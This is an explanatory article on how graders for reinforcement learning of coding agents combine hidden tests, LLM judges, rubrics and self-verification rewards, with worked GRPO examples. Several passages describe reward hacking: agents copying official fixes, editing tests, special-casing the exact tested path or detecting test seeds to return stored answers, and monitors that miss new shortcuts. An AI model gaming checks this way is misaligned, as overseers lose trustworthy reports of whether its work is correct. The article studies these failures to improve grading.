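# Layered graders in reinforcement learning for coding agents: tests, LLM judges and rewards for self-verification

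## How a grader turns a coding session into a reward

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, usually a file editor, a search function and a command line. It receives a task in plain language, such as a bug report, then opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the output. When it stops, it leaves a changed set of files. Companies that build coding agents take a general language model and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt, including every command, edit and message, is a *rollout*. The *grader*, which is the whole scoring procedure, gives each rollout a number called the *reward*. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

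Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check much of the work. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies compilation, unit tests and runtime traces as readily available automated signals. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Graders for code have typically relied on such tests alone, but many now add other layers, such as a language model that scores the style of the change, a signal for whether the agent tested its own work, or a monitor that searches the session for cheating. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses tests, rubrics and an agent that tries out the finished product. Designers who use more than one layer must also decide how to combine the scores, and a poorly chosen formula can make even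 well-designed layers much less useful.

### From the prompt to the update

Suppose a library for handling dates raises an error on 29 February, and the prompt is a user's bug report. The training system copies the project's repository into an isolated container, gives the policy the prompt and its tools, and lets it work. It repeats this with fresh copies until it has a group of rollouts for the task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the loop for a commercial coding agent as sampling a problem, simulating a group of rollouts, and updating the model according to the quality of the solutions.

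The rollouts differ because the model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. In the date example, one rollout might correct the leap-year rule in two lines. Another might catch the error and silently return 28 February. A third might rewrite the whole module, and a fourth might correct the rule and add a test for it.

The grader gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm then compares the rewards within the group. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It turns rewards into *advantages*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as

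$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. A rollout above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of the text that the policy produced in it. A negative advantage lowers that probability.

Every token (a word or part of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the line that fixed the bug from the forty lines around it. If the successful rollouts on some task also happened to contain long comments, the update makes long comments more likely along with the fix. This is one way training can produce habits that no layer of the grader was designed to reward.

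When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. This is common with pass/fail rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, the paper puts the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. The figure would differ for code, but it suggests how much computation a pure pass/fail grader can waste and why a finer-grained score looks attractive.

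### What each layer can and cannot detect

Hidden tests usually come from the project's own history. Developers once fixed the bug in a pull request (a proposed change that others review before it enters the project), which often included tests. The builders of the training task restore the repository to its state before the fix, hold the tests back, and run them after the agent has finished. The score is typically 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise, though some graders use the fraction that pass. In the date example, a hidden test might run the library on "29 February 2024" and check the answer. The Qwen team at Alibaba (2026) points out in *The Verification Horizon* that such tests evaluate only the final state of the repository. The score doesn't reflect how the agent got there, how readable the code is, or whether the agent needlessly changed another file, provided that the tests still pass.

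An LLM judge is a language model that reads the patch (the set of changes to the code) and scores it, often against a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. It can assess things that have no expected output, such as whether a function duplicates an existing one, whether a name is misleading, or whether the change is much larger than the bug required. But it cannot establish that the code works just by reading it. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of web pages, where form validation and navigation depend on behaviour at run time and a screenshot captures a single state of the page. A judge that operates the running program, clicking and typing as a user would, can check some of this behaviour, but only for the actions it tries.

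The self-verification signal uses the rollout, which records whether the agent ran tests after its last edit and what they printed. The rollout alone does not show whether those tests could have exposed a fault.

A *behaviour monitor* also uses the whole rollout, but to detect shortcuts. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* checks the command history, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files and the final patch for signs of a shortcut, such as a search for the original pull request, and lowers the reward when it finds one. It relies on a list of known patterns, so a new kind of shortcut goes unpunished until somebody notices it and extends the list. It also doesn't check whether an honest patch is correct.

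These limits cause two kinds of grading error. A *false positive* is a bad solution that the grader accepts, so training reinforces wrong behaviour. The rollout that returned 28 February would be one if the hidden tests checked only that the library no longer raised an error. A *false negative* is a good solution that the grader rejects, so training penalises right behaviour. This can happen when a test calls an internal function by a name that wasn't in the bug report.

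*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that does not do what the designers wanted. The Qwen team treat it as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive occurs when an honest but wrong attempt passes because of a gap in the tests. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a weakness, for example by copying the official fix from the internet or editing the tests. A copied fix may well be correct, but it passes the tests just as the agent's own work would, so the update reinforces copying.

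### Paying for a check, or for what the check finds

The term "self-verification reward" can mean either a reward for the agent's act of checking its work or a reward for what the check achieves.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a system for training agents on repository tasks in which an auxiliary model writes a weighted rubric for each issue. One type of criterion covers whether the agent avoids repeating useless validation and follows a coherent pattern of locating the fault, editing and verifying. An agent can meet this type of criterion even if the patch it submits is broken.

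For the latter, the grader has to measure how good the check was. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write test suites for single functions, a narrower job than a full coding session, and scores each suite as

$$q = 0.2 \cdot \text{corr} + 0.8 \cdot \text{mut}$$

Here corr is the fraction of the tests that pass on a correct reference implementation, and mut is the mutation score, the share of deliberately faulty versions of the function that the suite catches. The formula gives no weight to coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests execute, because a model could earn a reward for coverage with assertions that a result "is not None", which execute the code but check almost nothing. A suite of these assertions that caught no faulty versions would score 0.2, while a suite of valid tests that caught three quarters of the faulty versions would score 0.8.

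Rewarding the act of checking is easier, since the grader needs only the transcript, and it may be enough to start a habit that the policy hardly has. The risk is that a minimal check earns as much as a useful one. Rewarding the result of checking requires a reference solution and a set of known faults, which someone has to prepare for each task. A third option is to give no separate reward for checking. An agent that tests its work finds more of its own mistakes and passes the hidden tests more often, so a reward for correctness already encourages checking indirectly.

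### Adding the layers up, and gating them

The simplest way to combine layers is a weighted sum. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader computes

$$R = 0.4\,T + 0.4\,s + 0.2\,v$$

where $T$ is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail, $s$ is a style score between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge, and $v$ is 1 if the agent ran any test of its own after its last edit. One rollout produces a patch that passes, in ugly code ($s = 0.3$) and without self-verification ($v = 0$). Its reward is 0.4 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.52. Another produces a patch that fails, in elegant code ($s = 0.9$), after the agent had dutifully run a test ($v = 1$). Its reward is 0 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56. The broken patch wins, and an update that compares these two rollouts moves the policy towards it.

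Under some published reward weights, a solution that fails every test can earn more than one that passes them all. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained small models with a reward that weighted correct formatting at 0.2, the fraction of tests passed at 0.3 and code quality at 0.5. A well-formatted solution that fails every test but has a quality score of 0.9 then earns 0.65, while a well-formatted solution that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.2 earns 0.60. How often such pairs occur is an empirical question.

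A designer who wants to keep the sum can give tests more than half of the total weight, so that no failing patch scores higher than a passing one. But in a group where every rollout fails, only the style and self-verification scores differ between attempts, so training still rewards the policy for doing well on those in patches that don't work.

A *gate* removes both problems by making one layer a condition for the rest. If $T$ multiplies the whole sum,

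$$R = T\,(0.4 + 0.4\,s + 0.2\,v)$$

the ugly patch that passes still earns 0.52 and the elegant one that fails earns 0. A group of failures now has four zeros and stays silent. Gates of this form are in use outside coding. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, computes a weighted average of rubric verdicts and multiplies it by 0 if any applicable mandatory requirement fails.

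With a gate, any mistake in the gating layer carries through to the final reward. A correct patch that an over-strict test rejects earns nothing, however highly the judge rates it, whereas the weighted sum would have given it some credit. A wrong patch that passes the tests can collect the full reward for style as well as the reward for passing.

### What the standard deviation does to small differences

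A gate ranks passing patches above failing ones. It does not affect how the policy learns from a group in which every patch passes, and such groups become common as the policy improves.

Suppose four rollouts on the date task all pass with $v = 1$, and the judge gives them style scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.72. Under the gated formula, their rewards are 0.880 and 0.888, a difference of 0.008. The mean is 0.884 and the standard deviation is 0.004, so the advantages are −1 and +1. In a second group, for comparison, one rollout fails and three pass with a reward of 0.88 each.

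| Group | Rewards | Advantages after division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass, style differs slightly | 0.880, 0.888, 0.880, 0.888 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −0.004, +0.004, −0.004, +0.004 |
| One fails, three pass | 0, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | −0.66, +0.22, +0.22, +0.22 |

In the rewards, the gap between a broken patch and a working one is 110 times the gap between the two style scores. After division the advantages are of the same order. A result from Bay and Yearick makes the comparison sharper. They prove that with pass/fail rewards, when $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, the GRPO update equals the contrast between the successful and the unsuccessful rollouts multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Shifting or stretching all the rewards in a group leaves its advantages unchanged, so the same multiplier applies to any group with just two reward levels. For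 the group that differs in style it is 0.50, and for the group that differs in correctness it is 0.43. By this measure the policy trains slightly harder on two hundredths of a style point than on the difference between working and broken code. (The actual size of each update also depends on how different the rollouts' texts are.)

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, states that after advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, their squares add up to the same total whatever the size of the reward differences, as long as there are any. If one reward in a group of eight is slightly higher than the other seven, which are equal, the group gets exactly the same advantages as one with a single full success and seven failures.

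Lowering the judge's weight therefore doesn't protect against this. If the weight on style in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.04, the rewards of the four passing rollouts differ by 0.0008 instead of 0.008. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages are still −1 and +1.

This matters because a difference of 0.02 in a judge's score may often reflect no difference in code quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), in work outside coding, notes that an LLM judge can score the same response differently when only its presentation changes, and that such errors can flip the sign of an advantage once they are about as large as the true gap between responses. When two patches are equally good, the true gap is zero, so the sign depends on chance.

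Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates how random errors in a pass/fail grader affect the training of a tool-using agent. If eight rollouts are all correct and the grader wrongly fails one, the failed rollout receives an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. (Sakib uses a slightly different standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.) With an error rate of 2% per rollout, 15% of all-correct groups of eight contain a spurious difference like this; with 10%, 57% do. An LLM judge that scores on a fine scale should produce spurious differences more often, since it will seldom give eight patches exactly the same score.

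*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, it adds no ranking within the group, so training depends on execution success alone. The judge influences the policy only through score differences within a group, and those differences also contain its noise.

Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division. Their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), uses only the reward minus the group mean. They were addressing a related distortion in mathematics training, where questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves have a small spread of rewards and so get extra weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes this effect as making nearly unanimous groups louder. Leaving out the division also helps with layered graders. In the last column of the table, the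 style differences move the advantages by only 0.004 and the failure moves them by 0.66, so the weights that the designer chose again determine how much each difference counts. Cursor left out the division for Composer 2 because it had inflated small differences in behaviour among equally correct rollouts.

Leaving out the division has a drawback, because the division also amplifies a rare success on a hard task. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. Omitting it keeps differences in reward proportional to differences in score, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. If the judge's scores for equally good patches range from 0.5 to 0.9, the rewards still differ by up to 0.16. A small but consistent preference, say for code with more comments, pushes training in the same direction at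 every step, and in groups where every patch passes, there is no difference in correctness to counteract it.

Another approach is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that this gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the total variation in reward. Robeyns and Aitchison kept the division by group, so their training amplified small differences. But much less of what it amplified was due to chance, because their quality score came from conventional code analysers, which should return the same number for the same code each time.

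### Why tests alone were not enough

Given these difficulties, a designer might prefer to drop the judge and rely on tests. The evidence against that has become quite detailed.

Much of the evidence about faulty tests comes from audits of benchmarks, which draw tasks from project histories, as training sets do. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was dropping the benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require implementation details that the prompt never specified. Others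 check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. OpenAI says the over-strict tests arose because developers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to serve as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

Such faults also reach training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared 873 patches with the official fixes. The patches came from rollouts that earlier researchers had used to train an open coding agent, and each rollout had been kept because its patch passed the tests. In 19.4% of cases, the patch and the official fix behaved differently on an input that the issue described. Many of these were harmless differences in ordering or formatting. A language model that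 reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human checked the labels. Some of the wrong fixes look like reward hacking. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test examined, and another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

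How much harm this does in training is less clear. Random grading errors tend to average out, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) measured the effect directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, training two versions of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on short Python exercises. One was rewarded by the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other by a stricter set of about a hundred. The original tests rewarded 2,821 solutions that the stricter set rejected, and an audit found that 47.6% of these were actually wrong. Yet the two versions' scores on exercises outside the training set ended only 0.2 percentage points apart. The share of rewarded errors did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so the trained model seems to have been repeating old mistakes rather than learning to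 exploit the tests. This is reassuring for small models over 400 training steps, but a stronger agent with a command line and an hour to work has far more to exploit.

Better tests would fix many of these faults, but they would not turn code quality into a reward. Robeyns and Aitchison built their grader because a pass rate does not measure maintainability, security or efficient use of resources. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, illustrates the size of that gap. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the original human patches. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human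 contributor would, and the newest of them dates from late 2025, so the proportion may be different now.

The maintainers' reasons included bugs in the core function, damage to other parts of the project, and poor code quality, meaning code that was verbose or ignored the project's standards. A more thorough test suite could have caught the bugs and the damage, but not the verbosity, because verbose code returns the same values as concise code.

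## Four research systems that score more than test results

Verbosity and other faults of style can sometimes be detected without a language model. Programmers have long used analysers, which read source code without running it and report unused variables, overcomplicated functions or unsafe calls. Robeyns and Aitchison turned the output of such tools into a reward. Their grader had no LLM judge, so noise from a judge can't explain anything that went wrong in their experiment.

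### A quality score from conventional analysers

Robeyns and Aitchison combined existing tools such as Pylint, Radon, Mypy and Bandit with checks of their own. The analysers look for problems of maintainability, security, performance and reliability in Python code. Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

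$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

Code without findings scores 1. A single low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score, while going from ten such findings to nine raises it only from 0.091 to 0.1. The formula therefore mostly rewards removing the last few findings, and the easiest way to have few findings is to write very little code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, found that optimising a single automated quality signal encourages gaming, including by policies that learned to produce trivial code.

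The grader also rewarded correct formatting and passing tests, which works against this, but the quality score had half the total weight. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three models of one to three billion parameters on 200 Python problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the problems, along with clumsy starter code for the models to improve. For the baseline, they trained each model the same way but without the quality score.

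| Model | Quality, baseline | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, baseline | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The gains in quality are unsurprising, since the analyser that measured them also supplied the reward. Such narrow measurement is common. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. Robeyns and Aitchison also had human raters compare 159 pairs of solutions, one from each version of the Qwen model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of cases.

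That is decent evidence that the analyser's score overlaps with what people mean by good code. But it covers only Qwen, the model whose correctness improved most, so some raters may have preferred code that looked more likely to work. The overlap is also imperfect, since in one published example the quality-trained model computes an MD5 hash and never uses it, although the analyser checks for both weak hashes and unused variables.

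OLMo's correctness score fell from 0.305 to 0.217, a drop of more than a quarter, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of correctness. With weights of 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality, that drop lowered the reward by 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026, while the gain in quality raised it by 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037. The weighted sum therefore gave the model a higher reward for writing cleaner programs that worked less often. On these averages, multiplying the quality score by the fraction of tests passed would have lowered the reward instead.

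Tests and program analysers complement each other. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that combining unit tests with program analysis in the reward substantially raised the share of programs that were both functional and of good quality, compared with either reward alone.

### Picking the best attempt and training on the scores

Unlike an analyser, tests can show whether a patch fixes the bug, but they need a working container for every task and usually return only pass or fail. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an LLM judge to estimate correctness without running any code.

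The judge reads the whole rollout and the final patch, then answers YES or NO on whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Shum and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team trained it on about 100,000 rollouts, mainly by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models, with test results as the labels. The judge therefore learned from the same fallible tests it was meant to supplement. To reduce labeling errors, the researchers removed tasks that no rollout had solved, since these typically have over-strict tests or vague descriptions.

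Researchers often evaluate such a judge by having an agent attempt each task several times and counting only the patch the judge scores highest. Early in the project, Shum and colleagues had two judges that performed similarly on this test, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points (judge A) and 4.5 points (judge B). When they then used each judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

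This is because selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score in the group. In an invented example, two of four attempts are correct, and a reliable judge and an unreliable judge score all four as follows.

| Attempt | Reliable judge's score | Resulting advantage | Unreliable judge's score | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.40 |
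| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.40 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.20 |

Both judges select a correct patch, so they score the same on a selection test. But training on the unreliable judge's scores discourages one correct attempt as strongly as it reinforces the other, and it also reinforces an incorrect attempt.

Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. One is AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct rollout higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5, the same as the unreliable judge in the example. The AUCs of the real judges A and B differed by 0.095.

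The other measure is calibration, meaning how well the scores match actual success rates. Of all the rollouts that score about 0.7, some 70% should be correct. To measure the expected calibration error, Shum and colleagues sort $n$ rollouts into ten bins $B_m$ by score and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct rollouts in a bin and conf is their average score. Judge A's error was about a third of judge B's.

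Graders with similar selection results can differ greatly in calibration. In one comparison, Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed rollouts from 2:1 to 1:8. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while the share of tasks solved by selecting from 32 attempts fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

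It is less clear how much calibration matters in its own right. A judge that gave every rollout the same score, equal to the overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Shum and colleagues' argument that a calibrated judge produces, on average, the same update as the true correctness labels therefore can't hold in general. A judge whose scores were all too high by 0.2 would be badly calibrated but would train the policy just as well, because shifting all the rewards in a group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. Calibration should matter more when the errors are uneven, or when the designer adds the score to a test result and needs its size to be meaningful.

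Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 rollouts from 500 tasks together. A judge can raise its AUC on such a pool by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, but that doesn't help in training, which compares only attempts at the same task.

Judges A and B differed on both measures and in their training data. A's training data came from a mixture of agents and task collections and had twice as many successes as failures. B's came from one collection and from rollouts by a different model than the policy, and had four times as many failures as successes. The comparison shows that selection is a poor guide to performance in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the property that made B fail.

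For the main training run, Shum and colleagues combined the finished judge with tests. If $s$ is the judge's score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing rollout can't outrank a passing one. When all the rollouts in a group finish but fail, only the judge's score separates them. Ranking failed rollouts this way is easier to defend when the judge scores correctness rather than style, because a failed patch with a high correctness score may at least be close to a fix.

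The policy was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and it made 16 attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 54.8% of tasks after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone. The four other benchmarks that Shum and colleagues used gave these results, in per cent:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
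|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks, and sampling error alone is about two points for each score, so that result would be weak by itself. The combined reward also beat tests on all four other benchmarks, which makes the result more persuasive. Kadam notes that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and contamination affects the benchmark, so absolute scores now mean little and are useful here mainly for comparing versions of the same model.

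With the judge as the only reward, the policy improved faster at first than with tests but then converged less well. Shum and colleagues attribute this to errors in the judge's unverified scores. The poorly calibrated judge in the last row was trained on only 5,000 rollouts. According to the paper, it was about as good at selection as the final judge, but its AUC was also lower, so poor calibration was not its only weakness.

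### Scoring the way an agent works

SWE-RM reads the whole rollout, but only to estimate whether the patch is correct. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to assess how the agent worked. They were concerned that tests give the same result to an agent that works efficiently and to one that tries to open files that don't exist, repeats failed edits and then recovers. Tests also give no credit to an agent that carefully reproduces the bug but makes a small mistake at the end.

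Their study, carried out at ByteDance, uses a rubric with four criteria of equal weight:

- **Workflow.** The agent should run the existing tests, find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the tests and the script again, test edge cases, and summarise the changes. The judge's instructions give strong priority to running tests and reproducing the bug if the agent hasn't yet done so.
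- **Information gain.** An action scores well if it is likely to reveal the cause of the bug or to lead to a correct fix.
- **Strategy.** The agent should use what it has already learned to narrow down the possibilities.
- **Error control.** The judge marks down syntax errors, irrelevant actions and repetition of commands that have already failed.

The agent, Seed-OSS-36B, proposes several actions at each step. The judge, a general reasoning model named Seed-1.6-thinking, gives each action up to four points per criterion, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. In a variant, the agent works ahead for five or seven steps in three separate copies of the environment, and the judge compares the results in pairs. In both versions, Huang and colleagues keep the finished rollout only if its patch passes the tests.

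Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent to imitate 500 of the rollouts they had kept. They call this "reinforced fine-tuning", but it is supervised learning on filtered data. They did not use the judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work. Their method therefore puts less pressure on the agent to satisfy the judge, because the agent doesn't go through thousands of updates that each favour whatever the judge scores highly.

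Before fine-tuning, the agent solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The baseline, which kept successful rollouts without using the judge, reached 36.6%. Choosing among three actions at each step raised this to 39.3%, and choosing among five raised it to 42.6%. The variant with longer segments reached 40.2% and 40.5%.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. The share of rollouts in which the agent ran tests rose from 81.7% in the baseline to between 86.9% and 89.6% with the judge. The agent created tests more often in two of the four versions with the judge and less often in the other two. Although the rubric emphasised reproduction scripts, the agent ran one in at most 9.8% of rollouts with the judge, compared with 6.6% in the baseline. Avoidable errors, such as looking for a nonexistent file, occurred in 32.7% of baseline rollouts and in 27.4% to 31.3% with the judge. Huang and colleagues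 identified tests and scripts by matching keywords, so their figures don't measure the quality of the tests.

Some of the judge's preferences were more specific than the rubric. It favoured viewing the first 400 lines of a file over the first 200, and combining two commands in one line over running just the first. Both save steps, and the fine-tuned agents used fewer steps on average. But the rubric didn't mention viewing more lines at a time, and training with a judge can give agents a preference like this even where it doesn't help.

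A larger complication is that the judge saw the correct patch, so it could steer the agent towards the right file before the agent had any evidence that the file mattered. This probably made the selected rollouts more successful and more direct, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the rubric from the benefit of knowing the answer. The agent therefore also learned to imitate choices that an observer with only the agent's information might not have made.

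The same caveat applies to a result with a stronger agent. Huang and colleagues first trained the 36B model on 500 rollouts by Claude Opus 4, which raised its score to 48.0%, above the judge's own 43%. Further fine-tuning on successful rollouts alone lowered the score to 46.8%, while fine-tuning with the judge's help raised it to 50.6%. They conclude that a judge can be weaker than the agent it guides, because checking work is easier than doing it. That is plausible, though having the answer at hand makes checking especially easy.

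An ordinary language model may also apply a rubric carelessly. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another coding agent, reports that an untrained judge did not follow its rubric strictly. The developers then trained a judge on rollouts in which people had marked the violations. The trained judge gave more weight to the whole rollout when assessing how the agent had validated its fix, and it made fewer mistakes from keyword matching.

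*SWE-TRACE* used a rubric score in reinforcement learning, a step the ByteDance study left open. If $s$ is the rubric score, a failing rollout gets a reward of $(1-\gamma)s$ and a passing one gets $\gamma + (1-\gamma)s$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, failures receive at most 0.2 and passes at least 0.8. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.1% for the same model trained on test results alone. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38.9% and 36.2%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

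When all attempts in a group pass or all fail, the rubric score alone determines the advantages, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The gains suggest that the rubric's rankings were informative overall, at least for these two models.

### Criteria written for one repository

ByteDance's rubric is the same for every task, so the judge has to work out what "progress" means for each bug. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Scale AI in which an agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for each issue before the judge sees any patch.

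The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets up to 30 turns to search and read files. It can't see the official fix or the hidden tests. It writes criteria under four headings: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the requirements of the issue, whether it avoids cheating and needless disruption, and whether it should behave correctly at run time. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and the patch and gives each criterion a verdict $s_i$ of 0 or 1. The score is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

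$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the rollout from the judge because earlier work had found that an agent's explanations can sway a judge. As a result, the rubric can't assess how the agent worked.

To test the method, they had two Qwen models attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 16 times and selected the patch with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with random choice as the floor and perfect choice as the ceiling.

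| Method of selection | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Agentic Rubrics gained 3.5 and 4.0 points over the next-best method and closed somewhat more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice. Its lead over agent-written tests is the most surprising, because tests run the code and the rubric judge only reads it. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that generated tests must run and must also distinguish good patches from bad ones. A similarity score can penalise a correct fix that takes another approach.

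Part of the gain comes from reading the repository. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, selection got worse by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. For one issue, the criterion written without access to the repository required the patch to modify "the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic". With access, the agent named the class and the file, which leaves the judge much less to interpret.

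Specific criteria also make the verdicts more stable. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, and the verdict changed for only 2% of them, compared with 9% of criteria written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. Sonnet's rubrics average more than 20 criteria, so if the instabilities are independent, about a third of rubrics that long contain at least one unstable criterion. This hardly affects selection, but in reinforcement learning it could give two equally good patches different rewards.

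The scores agree well with the hidden tests, with a ROC-AUC of 0.886 on patches by Qwen3-32B. Passing patches typically score between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones vary widely, often scoring around 0.4 to 0.5. As in *SWE-RM*, the ROC-AUC pools attempts at different tasks, so it may overstate how well the rubric ranks attempts at the same task. *SWE-RM* reports lower values for the same measure, but the results aren't comparable because the patches come from different agents.

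Tests accept some bad patches, so a rubric's scores ideally shouldn't agree with them perfectly. For example, one patch for the plotting library Matplotlib prevented a crash when saving a figure that contained a small inset chart. It did this by returning a box of zero size when the necessary information was missing. All the tests passed, but the layout of the saved figure now ignored the inset. The rubric required the fix to preserve the inset's position and size, so the patch lost points.

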